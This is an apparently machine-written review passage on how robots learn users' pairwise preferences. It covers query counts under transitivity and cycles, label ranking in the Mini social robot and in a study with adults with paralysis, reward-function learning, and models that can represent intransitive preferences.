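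Brinker (2004), in *Active Learning of Label Ranking Functions*, reduced the number of people instead of the number of questions for each person. In active learning, the program chooses its own training examples. Brinker's version for RPC starts with ten random people and then repeats these steps:

1. Train the pairwise classifiers on everyone who has answered so far.
2. For each remaining person, find the pair of labels on which the classifiers are least certain.
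3. Choose the person with the least certain prediction of all, and ask for their full ranking.

On a four-label dataset about vehicle outlines, RPC did as well with 50 chosen examples as with 100 random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.82 in both cases. In a simulation with ten labels, 20 chosen examples gave a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for 20 random ones. But with 15 or 20 labels in the same simulation, a version of RPC that sums probabilities ended up slightly better with random examples.

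Brinker reduces the number of answers needed by asking informative people, not by relying on transitivity. However, each answer must be a complete ranking, so someone with cyclic preferences could not answer accurately. Ranking 27 configurations is also a lot of work for each person.

### Asking one person about every pair

For a single user, the number of questions depends heavily on transitivity. Suppose the robot has three speeds, three distances and two levels of talking, which makes 18 configurations and 153 pairs. If the user's preferences are transitive, they match one of 18!, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁵, rankings. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of the remaining rankings, so finding the right one takes at least 53 questions (log₂(18!) ≈ 52.5). A simple procedure needs at most 59. It adds the configurations to a sorted list one at a time, comparing each new one with the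 middle of the list, then with the middle of the half it belongs in, and so on.

If cycles are possible, there are 2¹⁵³ possible sets of preferences, so by the same argument the program needs 153 questions. Whatever the user has said about 152 of the pairs, either answer to the last question is still possible. A program might predict that answer, as models that share information between pairs do, but only by relying on some regularity in the user's preferences other than transitivity.

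Three answers are enough to reveal a cycle in a user's preferences, but ruling out all cycles among 18 configurations takes at least 144 of the 153 possible questions. Suppose all the answers so far fit one ranking. If the program hasn't asked about two configurations that have a third between them in the ranking, the missing answer could complete a cycle, so the program can skip only pairs of neighbours. It also can't skip two pairs that share a configuration, because if the user reversed both, those three configurations would form a cycle. A list of 18 contains at most nine pairs of neighbours that don't overlap, so the program can skip at most nine questions.

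The table shows how these numbers grow, assuming the user never makes a mistake. The last row is for merge sort, a standard sorting method.

| Task | 18 options | 27 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record every preference, allowing cycles | 153 | 351 | 4,950 |
| Confirm that there are no cycles | at least 144 | at least 338 | at least 4,900 |
| Find the ranking, assuming there are no cycles (lower bound for the worst case) | 53 | 94 | 525 |
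| Find the ranking by merge sort (worst case) | 59 | 104 | 573 |

### Sorting robot faces

In *HAPI*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used merge sort to rank 100 images of the face of an android called Nikola for each of six emotions, such as happiness or anger. Six participants chose the stronger expression in pairs of images. Merge sort splits the images into smaller and smaller groups, then combines sorted groups by repeatedly comparing the strongest remaining expression in each. Each participant needed at most 573 comparisons per emotion, instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair.

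This saving comes entirely from assuming transitivity. Yang and colleagues write that merge sort makes the ranking "consistent and non-cyclic", but it does so by skipping the comparisons that could complete a cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If merge sort first sorts B and C and then adds A, it finds that A beats B and returns A, B, C without comparing A with C. If it first sorts A and B and then adds C, it finds that C beats A and returns C, A, B without comparing B with C. Yang and colleagues shuffled the images for each participant, so the ranking from a participant with cyclic preferences would have depended on the shuffle.

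They also report perfect agreement between the rankings and the participants' answers, with a Kendall's tau of 100 percent. Merge sort always returns a ranking that agrees with every answer it received, so random answers would get the same score, and the result isn't evidence of transitivity.

Yang and colleagues then trained a neural network on pairs of images labelled according to these rankings. Each participant had directly given at most 12 percent of the 4,950 preferences in their ranking, and the rest were inferred. The network gives each image a score, so it also assumes transitivity. For most emotions, it correctly predicted more than 80 percent of the preferences among images it had not seen in training. They used it to design new expressions, and in an online survey its versions of anger, happiness and surprise did better than those from an earlier model or from experts. Transitivity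 was probably a reasonable assumption here, since judging which of two smiles is stronger is more like comparing the lengths of two lines than weighing speed against noise.

A sorting program can check this assumption by asking the user a few of the questions it skipped. After 59 questions about 18 configurations, at least 94 pairs have not been compared. The best pairs to ask about are probably those far apart in the ranking, because if the ranking is right, the user should have a clear preference and rarely make a mistake. Pairs that are far apart are also the ones for which Tversky's participants reversed their choices.

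### Allowing for mistakes

All these numbers increase if people make mistakes. Suppose a user gives the wrong answer one time in ten, independently each time. If the program asks about each of the 153 pairs once, about 15 answers will be wrong. If it asks three times and takes the majority, the chance of an error for each pair falls to

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

so about four pairs will be wrong after 459 questions. The program can get the same result with fewer questions by asking a third time only when the first two answers differ. This happens for 18 percent of pairs, so the average total is about 334.

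Getting every pair right is much harder. For a 95 percent chance of no errors, the program needs 11 answers per pair, or 1,683 in total. Users in the study by Shankar and colleagues made about 41 comparisons in half an hour, and at that pace 1,683 would take more than 20 hours. The calculation also assumes that users don't remember and repeat their earlier answers.

Mistakes also reduce the advantage of sorting. If the first comparison for a new configuration is wrong, the configuration ends up in the wrong half of the list, and no later answer reveals the error. Asking each of the 59 questions three times would take 177 answers, more than asking about every pair once.

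### Finding only the best option

A robot that needs just one configuration may not need a full ranking. Dey (2016), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, describes how many questions it takes to find an option that beats every other, or to show that there is none. In the worst case, the answer for n options is

2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Dey credits this result to Balasubramanian and colleagues in 1997 and notes that Procaccia rediscovered it in 2008. For 18 configurations it gives 30 questions, and for 27 it gives 48.

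The method runs a knockout tournament, then compares the champion with every configuration it hasn't faced. With 18 configurations, the knockout takes 17 comparisons. Every configuration except the champion loses once, so only the champion can be the overall winner. In a balanced tournament, the champion has already beaten at least four others, so the second step takes at most 13 more comparisons. If the champion loses any of them, there is no overall winner.

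This saves 123 questions without assuming transitivity. If we assume transitivity, the program can stop after the first 17 comparisons, so the check adds at most 13 questions. Those extra questions seem worth asking to confirm that the robot's configuration really is the user's favourite. However, the method has no procedure for cases without an overall winner, and it doesn't find cycles among the other configurations.

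The obvious fallback is to choose the option with the most wins, but Dey proves that this can require asking about every pair. If the 27 configurations are arranged in a circle and each beats the next 13, they all have 13 wins and tie for first place. Suppose the program has asked about every pair except one, in which X beats Y. If Y beat X instead, X would have only 12 wins and no longer tie for first, so the program can't determine whether X is among the winners until it asks. The same is true of every pair, so it needs all 351 answers. Dey shows that finding the top option of a ranking that agrees with as many answers as possible can also require asking about every pair. These two rules correspond to voting and Kemeny rankings in RPC, so both can need every pair when one person's answers are zeros and ones.

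Fewer questions are enough if any cycle among the top options is small. Dey considers the smallest group of options whose members all beat everything outside it. If this group has at most a fixed number of members, the number of questions grows roughly as n log n instead of n². This assumption is weaker than transitivity because it allows a cycle among the best few options and any cycles among the worse ones.

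### Finding a nearly optimal ranking

Ailon (2012), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, looks for a full ranking when the answers may contain cycles. The goal is a ranking that contradicts as few of the person's preferences as possible, including those the program never asks about. For any chosen tolerance ε between 0 and 1, Ailon's algorithm finds a way of dividing the options into ordered groups that still allows a ranking with at most 1 + ε times the minimum number of contradictions. It works roughly as follows:

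1. Choose an option at random, compare all the others with it, and divide them into better and worse. Repeat this within each part until all the options are in order.
2. Look for options that would fit better elsewhere in the list. To judge a move, compare the option with a random sample of those it would pass.
3. Split the list in two and repeat step 2 on each part. Stop splitting when a part is very small or has so many conflicts that every ranking of it would contradict many answers.

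In a part with many conflicts, a random sample of the answers is enough to find a good order, because a few extra contradictions make little difference to an already large total. The same few would matter where the answers hardly conflict, so the algorithm chooses its questions more carefully there.

The expected number of questions is at most a constant times ε⁻⁶ n log⁵ n. For very large n, this is far below the number of pairs, but it gives no useful guarantee for 18 or 27 configurations. Even if we ignore the constant, let ε be almost 1 and use natural logarithms, the formula falls below the number of pairs only once there are about a million options. The algorithm might need far fewer questions in practice, since the formula is only an upper bound.

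Ailon doesn't assume that the person's preferences are transitive. The algorithm needs fewer questions because it produces a nearly optimal ranking instead of an optimal one, but a ranking can't show where the cycles are. Ailon attributes intransitive answers to human mistakes or irrationality, and on that view losing the cycles does no harm.

### Learning a reward function

Most robotics research reduces the number of questions by assuming that the user has a reward function, a utility function for the robot's behaviour. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) start with a large space of possible reward functions and choose each question to rule out as much of it as possible.

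A simple example shows why this is efficient. Suppose the user's utility is

u = w × speed + (1 − w) × quietness,

where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The program first offers a choice between a gain in speed and an equal gain in quietness. If the user chooses speed, w is more than 1/2. The next question offers a gain in speed that is only a third as large as the gain in quietness, and the answer shows whether w is more than 3/4. Each answer halves the range, so after ten questions the program knows w to within about 0.001. It can then predict the user's preference between almost any two behaviours, including ones the user has never seen.

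This assumes much more than transitivity, since it also requires knowing which features matter and how they combine. In return, the number of questions no longer depends on the number of behaviours. Sadigh and colleagues tested their method on autonomous driving, where it learned the reward function faster than methods without active question selection.

Recent studies with people use very few questions. *CRED* (2026) asked participants 6 questions per task, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asked 10. But in both studies, the researchers decided in advance which reward function was correct. *CRED* conveyed it through the task instructions, and *Asking Smarter Questions* showed participants three examples of the robot behaving according to it. This let the researchers measure how accurately the program learns, but it doesn't show how many questions are enough to learn people's own preferences,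 which might include cycles.

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* avoided this problem by studying how a robot should signal what it is doing, since people can have their own opinions about that. The robot could show any of 5,192 videos on its screen, which make about 13.5 million pairs, too many to ask about them all. The researchers first let 25 people browse the robot's behaviours, and learned which features people care about from what they chose to look at more closely. With these features, the program needed fewer interactions to learn the preferences of 42 other people than with features learned from the behaviours alone.

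Choosing questions for the information they are expected to give doesn't always reduce the number needed. In a simulation, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) measured how many questions a program needed to predict preferences with an error rate of 10 percent. It needed 958 random questions, 563 questions chosen for the most expected information about the reward function, or 413 chosen by a method that also looked ahead. With more features, the advantage of the most informative questions over random ones shrank, and with the largest number of features they did worse.

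Informative questions can also be hard to answer. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) explains that a question gives the most information when the program predicts that the user will like all the options equally. If the options are also hard to tell apart, the answer may depend more on chance than on the user's preferences, so the study favours options that look clearly different. It asks users to rank several behaviours at once, which is another way to save questions by assuming transitivity. For example, a ranking of four behaviours contains six pairwise preferences but can't contain a cycle.

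A program can also learn preferences without asking any questions. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) uses 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements. Each correction suggests that the person prefers the new movement to the planned one. The moment when the person steps in is also informative. One version of the method assumes that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until then, so every earlier moment is better than every later one. These comparisons put the moments in a single order, and Wang uses them to train a function that gives each moment a value. The method therefore assumes transitivity both when it creates the preferences and when it learns from them.

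## What happened when label ranking was tried with robots?

A social robot called Mini used ranking by pairwise comparison (RPC) to suggest activities, and people liked its suggestions better than random ones. In a separate study, adults with paralysis compared pairs of robot configurations but stopped after about a quarter of the pairs. Neither study tested whether label ranking captures cyclic preferences.

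### Mini's training data

Researchers at University Carlos III of Madrid built the robot Mini to entertain older adults and help with cognitive stimulation therapy. It has a touch screen and can run quizzes, read out the news, tell jokes and play music. In *An adaptive decision-making system supported on user preference predictions*, Maroto-Gómez, Castro-González and colleagues (2022) wanted Mini to suggest activities that a new user would enjoy, without first learning from that user's reactions. They found no earlier work that used label ranking for this purpose in social robots.

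The system fits the standard definition of label ranking. Each instance is a person, and the labels are activities or groups of activities. The training data came from an online survey with 473 replies, of which the researchers used 471. (They write that they rejected three, which would leave 470.) The respondents were 30 years old on average, although the robot is mainly for older people, and 96 percent were Spanish. Each respondent's description had 21 features:

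- seven facts about their life, such as age, education, occupation and how often they exercise;
- two habits, namely whether they use electronic devices for entertainment and how much initiative they take, on a scale from 1 to 5;
- twelve yes-or-no interests, such as sport, reading, video games and cooking.

Respondents also rated 29 activities from 0 to 5. The researchers turned these ratings into rankings by putting higher-rated activities first and breaking ties at random. If someone gave comedy videos a 5, film trailers and sports videos a 3 each, and cooking videos a 1, comedy would come first, cooking would come last, and the other two would go between them in random order.

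Rankings made this way can't contain a cycle, because each activity gets a single number, as it would from a utility function. Some respondents might have preferred comedy to trailers, trailers to sports and sports to comedy if they had compared them in pairs, but they couldn't express this in ratings. Random tie-breaking also turns indifference into a strict preference, so a person who rated everything 5 got an arbitrary ranking. Ratings did save respondents a lot of work, since comparing all 29 activities in pairs would have taken 406 questions.

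Maroto-Gómez and colleagues split the task into eight small ranking problems. One ranks the three main categories (games, multimedia and information), another ranks the six kinds of multimedia, and the rest rank the activities within a group, such as styles of music. This requires 72 pairwise classifiers, compared with 406 for a single ranking of all the activities. The drawback is that Mini picks a category before an activity, so someone who loves quizzes but dislikes every other game might rarely get a quiz.

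### How accurate were the predictions?

The researchers compared RPC with a method called Top Label as Class. Both used random forests, which are collections of decision trees trained on random samples of the data. RPC trains a separate forest for each pair of labels. Top Label as Class trains only one forest, using each person's favourite label in place of their full ranking. To predict a new person's ranking, it finds the training examples that reach the same end point as that person in each tree, and combines their full rankings with a Borda count.

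The table shows results from ten-fold cross-validation, with both methods using the same rule to split the trees. A Kendall's tau of 1 means a perfect prediction.

| Ranking problem | Labels | Pairs RPC predicted correctly | Tau: RPC | Tau: Top Label as Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main categories | 3 | 86% | 0.726 | 0.725 |
| Games | 3 | 99% | 0.987 | 0.764 |
| Multimedia | 6 | 99% | 0.972 | 0.732 |
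| Information | 6 | 99% | 0.976 | 0.653 |
| Photos | 4 | 81% | 0.612 | 0.609 |
| Videos | 4 | 71% | 0.401 | 0.406 |
| Audiobooks | 3 | 87% | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Music | 7 | 70% | 0.381 | 0.373 |

Maroto-Gómez and colleagues chose RPC for the robot because it generally gave better predictions, although it took almost five times as long to train on the music problem. But RPC was clearly better only for games, multimedia and information. On the other five problems, the two methods differed by less than 0.01, much less than the variation between test runs.

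The near-perfect results are also hard to reconcile with random tie-breaking. If a coin flip decides the order of two activities, no program can predict that order more than half the time. So if a share t of all pairs are ties, the best possible accuracy is 1 − t/2. RPC's accuracy on the information problem was 98.86 percent, which would mean that at most 2.3 percent of pairs were ties. Six activities make 15 pairs, so the average respondent would have had at most 0.34 ties, and about two-thirds of respondents or more would have had none. If ratings were whole numbers, a person would have to use each rating from 0 to 5 exactly once to avoid ties.

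It seems very unlikely that two-thirds of people did this. Many would surely have given the same rating to national and international news, for example. Perhaps the software broke ties predictably, such as by the order of the activities on the list, and the classifiers learned that order. If so, the high scores would be weak evidence of how well the program predicts preferences, and most of the evidence that RPC is better than Top Label as Class would disappear.

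Maroto-Gómez and colleagues suggest that predictions get worse as the number of labels grows. The music results fit this, but the two problems with six labels have some of the best scores, and the videos problem, with only four labels, has one of the worst.

They don't compare either method with a program that ignores a person's age, habits and interests and predicts the same average ranking for everybody. If most people prefer multimedia to games, such a program would get many pairs right too. Without this comparison, the results don't show how much this information improved the predictions.

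### How Mini uses the ranking

When Mini chooses an activity by itself, it doesn't always pick the one at the top of the ranking. It picks option a with probability

p(a) = e^(R(a)/τ) / Σ e^(R(b)/τ),

where R(a) is the predicted score of the option, the sum covers all the options at that level, and τ is a "temperature" that controls how random the choice is. (It has nothing to do with Kendall's tau.)

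For one user, a 50-year-old woman, the predicted scores were 2.34 for multimedia, 1.54 for information and 0.98 for games. At the usual temperature of 0.1, Mini would choose multimedia more than 99.9 percent of the time. The program occasionally raises the temperature to 100, which makes the three probabilities almost equal and lets the user discover something new.

The formula needs one number for each option, so a cycle in RPC's predictions could affect Mini's behaviour only by changing those numbers. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues don't report whether the classifiers ever predicted a cycle.

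This woman had the lowest score for initiative, so Mini would make all the choices for her. Users with a high score choose for themselves from menus on the touch screen, with the activities they are predicted to like at the top. For people in between, whether the robot or the user chooses is random at each step. A wrong prediction matters less in a menu, because the user can scroll past it.

### The trial with 22 people

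To test the system, Maroto-Gómez and colleagues invited 22 people, aged 41 on average, to spend about ten minutes with Mini. Everyone first filled in a questionnaire about their features. The robot then selected three activities for each person, using the predicted preferences for 11 of them and choosing at random for the other 11.

Afterwards, participants answered six questions about how well the activities suited them and whether the robot seemed to adapt to them. The group with personalised activities gave higher ratings, and the difference was statistically significant (Mann–Whitney U = 16.5, p = 0.003). This U value means that the person with personalised activities gave the higher rating in about 86 percent of the 121 possible pairs of one person from each group, counting ties as half.

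Participants also completed the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of questions about how people perceive robots. They rated the personalised robot significantly more likeable and intelligent. The researchers had expected a smaller difference in how lively the robot seemed, but found no significant one. As expected, they also found no significant difference in how humanlike or safe it seemed.

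People noticed and liked the personalised choices, at least in a short session. But a comparison with random suggestions doesn't show whether the pairwise method was needed. The robot might have done just as well with Top Label as Class, with a method that learns a score for each activity, or by offering everyone the most popular activities. To test RPC itself, a trial would have to give another group suggestions from one of these alternatives. Testing whether RPC can handle cycles would also require participants whose preferences were known to be cyclic.

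The trial didn't check the predicted rankings against the participants' own rankings either. Participants judged only the three activities they tried, so a program could succeed by finding a few enjoyable activities, even if the rest of its ranking was wrong.

Maroto-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that they need more participants and longer studies. They used an online survey because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they point out that people may not know how much they will like an activity they have never tried with the robot. Interests can also change during a session. They planned to correct the initial predictions with user feedback.

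### Ten adults with paralysis

RPC learned from other people's ratings, so Mini's users never had to compare pairs of activities. Shankar and colleagues, who claimed that label ranking captures cycles, asked each user for comparisons directly. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot preparing a meal and used three methods to express their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it announced what it was doing.

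| Method | Time | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire about the settings | 4 min 10 s | yes |
| Comparisons of pairs of configurations | 30 min | 41 ± 2 of 153 pairs |
| Spoken or written feedback in the user's own words | 6 min 16 s | yes |

Participants compared only 41 of the 153 pairs (27 percent) in 30 minutes, or about 44 seconds per pair. At that rate, comparing all 153 would have taken an hour and 52 minutes without breaks, about 18 times as long as giving spoken or written feedback. Shankar and colleagues report that severe mental and physical fatigue cut the comparisons short.

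The researchers also measured workload, using ratings of demands such as effort and frustration. Workload was significantly lower with spoken or written feedback than with the pairwise comparisons. The questionnaire was not very demanding either, although participants found it more frustrating than giving feedback in their own words.

This is good evidence that comparing every pair is too much to ask of people with severe motor impairments. The sample is small, but the gap in time is so large that more participants would be unlikely to reverse it. But the evidence applies only to asking about every pair, not to pairwise questions in general. The next table uses this study's pace to estimate how long other approaches from the previous section would take for 18 configurations, which make 153 pairs. It assumes that users make no mistakes and don't slow down.

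| Goal | Questions | Time at 44 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Record every preference, allowing cycles | 153 | 1 h 52 min |
| Find the full ranking, assuming there are no cycles | up to 59 | 43 min |
| Find an option that beats all others, or show that none does, allowing cycles | up to 30 | 22 min |
| Find the favourite, assuming there are no cycles | 17 | 12 min |
| Learn a reward function, as in two recent studies | 6 to 10 | 4 to 7 min |

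The last approach would take about as long as the questionnaire or the spoken feedback, but it makes the strongest assumptions. Even if cycles are possible, a program that chose each question based on earlier answers could find a user's overall favourite in 22 minutes, which is less time than participants spent comparing pairs.

Shankar and colleagues state that 41 comparisons is close to the minimum for an intransitive model, but they don't explain how they got this figure. Forty-one comparisons can't be enough to record all of someone's preferences if cycles are possible, because that takes all 153. Even without cycles, finding a full ranking takes at least 53 comparisons in the worst case with any method, and 59 with merge sort. Forty-one would be more than enough to find an option that beats all the others, but that doesn't require a model of the user's other preferences.

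### What the unfinished comparisons leave open

Shankar and colleagues couldn't complete a label-ranking model for any participant because 112 of the 153 pairs were unanswered. Pooling everyone's answers would not have helped much, since ten people gave about 410 answers, an average of 2.7 per pair, which is far too few to train a classifier that accounts for differences between users. The study therefore doesn't show how well label ranking would have predicted anyone's preferences.

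The study also doesn't report whether any participant's answers formed a cycle. Some of the data needed to check this might exist. If the 41 pairs were a random selection, each participant would have compared all three pairs in about 15 of the 816 possible triples. But someone with no cyclic preferences who made a mistake on one answer in ten would produce one or two cycles among these 15 by chance, so the researchers would also have had to repeat some questions to tell real cycles from mistakes. The study therefore gives no evidence that these users had the cyclic preferences that were the reason for choosing label ranking.

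Shankar and colleagues didn't compare the robot behaviour resulting from the three methods either. They explain that they couldn't because the pairwise models were incomplete. Their method also produces general rules, whereas a questionnaire gives fixed settings for a particular context. They therefore don't claim that their rules are better than what a complete set of comparisons would have produced.

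The method uses a large language model to turn a user's comments into rules for the robot. The model first uses a framework from occupational therapy to identify physical and psychological needs in the comments, such as a need to feel safe. A second step turns these needs into a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that select the robot's settings. Another language model then checks that the rules are complete and logically consistent.

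The checks on this system were mostly encouraging. Two experts reviewed the 42 needs and other beliefs that the model had inferred, traced all of them back to the decision trees, and found no invented content. When the researchers deliberately introduced errors into 360 decision trees, the automatic judge scored them with about 97 percent accuracy. Participants mostly agreed that the settings suited them and said they would be willing to use the robot. Three occupational therapists reviewed the rules for safety. Shankar and colleagues report that the therapists' ratings were high and were within one point of each other 90 percent of the time. However, the therapists criticised the system for not adapting over time, for example by making fewer announcements as a user became more comfortable.

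Participants judged only rules made from their own comments, with none from another method for comparison, and the robot didn't carry out the rules. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that language feedback leads to better behaviour than a questionnaire, which was faster. Shankar and colleagues prefer language because researchers would have to write a new questionnaire for each new ability or situation, while users can comment on anything.

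A decision tree of this kind can't represent cyclic preferences. It can express context, such as "move slowly near the wheelchair", but it gives only one group of settings for each situation and doesn't record which of two other configurations the user would prefer. Shankar and colleagues criticise pairwise methods for assuming transitivity, but their solution reduces the burden by not recording preferences between configurations at all.

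The researchers list several other limitations. All the participants could speak or type, so the method might work less well for people who rely on slower or less reliable communication aids. Errors in one step could carry over into the next. The researchers didn't formally test how much each step contributed, although leaving out the clinical reasoning caused severe logical errors in a pilot. The system can't learn while the robot is in use. A simulated kitchen task also can't show whether people would feel comfortable during activities with physical contact, such as being fed by a robot.

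### Other uses in robotics

Label ranking has also helped robots with tasks that don't involve anyone's preferences. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues mention earlier work that used images to rank ways of grasping an object, and other work that ranked possible uses of unfamiliar objects. *Self-Supervised Damage-Avoiding Manipulation Strategy Optimization via Mental Simulation* (Doernbach, 2017) used RPC to decide the order in which a robot should remove objects from a shipping container or a supermarket shelf.

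In this system, the instance is a scene and the labels are the objects in it. A physics simulator removes the objects in different orders and measures how much the others move, since an object that shifts or falls may break. The best order becomes a training example. For a scene with four objects, RPC learns from 194 features, such as the objects' positions and how much of each one is visible. Simulation and training can run overnight, and predictions for a new scene are fast enough to use while the robot is working.

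The learned comparisons reflect physics and the robot's construction, although Doernbach calls them "preference patterns". For instance, a robot that used only its right arm tended to take objects on the right first. Each training example was a complete order of removal, so these data contained no cycles either.

More recent work on personal preferences mostly uses other methods. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* says that personalisation in social robots typically relies on large language models or reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from the results of its actions. According to its abstract, these approaches don't fully capture preferences or use them well to rank possible actions, which is the kind of task label ranking was designed for.

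The team behind Mini has itself turned to reinforcement learning. In *Personalizing Activity Selection in Assistive Social Robots*, Maroto-Gómez, Malfaz and colleagues (2024) point out that their 2022 system did not adapt to feedback. Their newer system keeps a score for each activity and moves that score part of the way towards the latest evidence of how much the user liked the activity. For example, if the score is 3, the user's new rating is 5 and the step size is 0.5, the score rises to 4.

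In the study, 24 people each spent at least 100 minutes with the robot over five or more sessions. The robot asked one group for a rating after every activity, estimated another group's ratings from how they interacted, and combined both methods for the last group. The combination produced scores closest to the ratings people had given before the sessions. This approach addresses the 2022 system's inability to correct a bad prediction, but it still gives each activity one number, so it can't represent a cycle of preferences.

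Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, cite the study by Shankar and colleagues as an example of adapting robots to individuals, but they don't use label ranking. Their program learns from many people, each of whom labels a few examples of robot behaviour as good or bad. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each person to the group whose reward function best explains their labels.
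2. Update each group's reward function, using mainly the labels from its own members.

Like RPC, this method makes up for having few answers from each person by learning from similar people, but it finds them through their answers rather than through features such as age and interests. It also requires less of each user, because users label only one behaviour at a time as good or bad. Kim and colleagues limit the number of groups partly because some assistive devices, such as medical exoskeletons, need safety checks that would be hard to repeat for every user's personal version. In simulated walking and running tasks with few, unreliable labels, their method did better than learning a separate reward function for each person and better than an existing method that used a single policy for everyone. However, the method gives each group a reward function, so it assumes that preferences within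 a group are transitive.

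## What else can represent cycles, and how can a robot act on one?

Several models can represent cycles without learning every pair of options separately. Some describe each option by two or more numbers instead of one, and others predict a comparison from earlier comparisons of similar options. A robot using such a model still needs a rule for when the predicted preferences form a cycle. The simplest is to ask the user, if they are there. Otherwise the robot can pick the option with the most votes, or vary its choices so that no single alternative would be better on average.

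### Giving each option two numbers

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option one number, its utility. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each option a vector, or list of numbers, and call the result the general preference model. In the simplest version, option i has two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and

log odds of i over j = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, so the two probabilities for a pair always add up to 1. If b is 1 for every option, the formula becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

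If b varies, the model can represent cycles. In the cup example, with the table (A), the wheelchair's tray (B) and holding the cup out (C), the predictions were P(A over B) = 0.9, P(B over C) = 0.8 and P(C over A) = 0.6. The log odds are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, and these vectors reproduce them:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (0, 2.20)
- C = (−0.63, −0.41)

For example, the formula gives 0 × (−0.41) − 2.20 × (−0.63) = 1.39 for B and C. If we draw the vectors as arrows from the centre of a graph, each option beats any option less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The arrows for A, B and C point in three directions around the centre, so each option beats the next one anticlockwise.

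Two numbers per option are not always enough. If a fourth option beats A, B and C, all three would have to lie within half a turn of it, but three options that form a cycle never fit into half a turn. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) reports this failure in an experiment with sets of four options, three in a cycle and one that beats them all. The two-number model did not learn the cycle, and a model with separate transitive and cyclic parts did better.

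The blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2016, also has a separate transitive part. Each option has a "blade" vector, a "chest" vector and an overall strength γ, and

log odds of i over j = bladeᵢ · chestⱼ − chestᵢ · bladeⱼ + γᵢ − γⱼ.

If each blade and chest is a single number and all the strengths are equal, this reduces to the two-number formula. A large γ lets an option beat everything in a cycle.

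Zhang and colleagues prove that their general preference model can represent any table of pairwise preferences if its vectors are long enough. They also tested it on four datasets of cycles, which they built from AI ratings of chatbot responses by judging each pair on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. The model predicted every comparison correctly. A Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score, got between 50 and 63 percent right, and no set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. The test shows that the general preference model can learn cycles that researchers put into the data, but it doesn't show that such cycles are common.

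### Learning from similar comparisons

Kernel methods use descriptions of the options. A kernel k(x, y) is a measure of how similar x and y are. Suppose a user has said that they prefer u to v, and the program has to predict whether they prefer x to y. It can measure how far the earlier answer supports x in two ways:

- sum: k(u, x) + k(v, y) − k(u, y) − k(v, x)
- product: k(u, x) × k(v, y) − k(u, y) × k(v, x)

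The program adds up this evidence over all the earlier answers, using learned weights. In the sum version, x gets credit for resembling the winner u regardless of y, so each option ends up with a single score and cycles are impossible. In the product version, x gets credit only if it resembles the winner and y also resembles the loser. *Learning intransitive reciprocal relations with kernel methods* (Pahikkala, Waegeman and colleagues, 2010) proposed the product version to learn cycles.

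As an extreme case, let k be 1 for identical options and 0 for all others, and suppose the user says they prefer A to B. The sum gives evidence of +1 for A over C and −1 for B over C. The product gives 0 for both, so the answer affects no other pair, as in ranking by pairwise comparison (RPC). With the product kernel, an answer about one pair therefore helps predict another only if the options in the two pairs are similar.

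A workshop paper on the same method, *From ranking to intransitive preference learning*, tested it on simulated players of rock-paper-scissors. The program learned from 1,000 games and then predicted how likely one new player was to beat another. When players nearly always chose their favourite move, the mean squared error was 0.00008 with the product and 0.132 with the sum. The sum therefore did slightly worse than always predicting an even chance, which gave 0.125. When players chose the three moves about equally often, predicting an even chance was the best method.

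*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2020) uses the product kernel in a Gaussian process, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The paper compares this model with a Gaussian process that learns a utility function, and with logistic regression on the features of both options. The table shows the share of unseen comparisons each method predicted correctly.

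| Data | Product kernel | Utility function | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests between chameleons | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Contests between lizards | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| American football matches | 59% | 51% | 65% |
| Which of two papers cites the other | 74% | 66% | 62% |

None of the four datasets records what anybody likes, so these results are weaker evidence than they appear for Chau and colleagues' view that inconsistent preferences are common in real data. Logistic regression is also transitive here. Chau and colleagues gave it every pair in both orders, which forces the weights for the second option to be the negatives of those for the first, so it amounts to a linear utility function. It beat the product kernel on football, and on chameleons it did 20 points better than the other utility function. Much of the gap between the first two columns must therefore have causes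 other than cycles.

The product kernel can also predict less accurately from sparse data when preferences are transitive. In a simulation by Chau and colleagues where a single utility function decided every comparison, the transitive Gaussian process predicted better from such data.

### How much data do these models need?

RPC learns each pair from answers about that pair alone. The models above need fewer answers if the preferences follow a simple enough pattern. The table shows how many numbers each model would have to learn about one user with 27 configurations.

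| Model | Numbers to learn | Cycles it can represent | Basis for predicting a pair the user hasn't compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 26 | none | the two utilities |
| Two numbers per option | 54 | some | the two vectors |
| Blade-chest with one-number blades and chests | 81 | more | the vectors and strengths |
| Product kernel | one weight per answer | any, with a rich enough kernel | answers about similar pairs |
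| Separate value for every pair | 351 | any | none |

Longer vectors can represent more cycles, but they require more parameters. According to *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), blade-chest models perform well when the length of the vectors grows in proportion to the number of options. The number of parameters then grows with the square of the number of options, as it does when every pair has its own value. These models are also hard to fit, because the search for the best vectors can get stuck on a poor solution.

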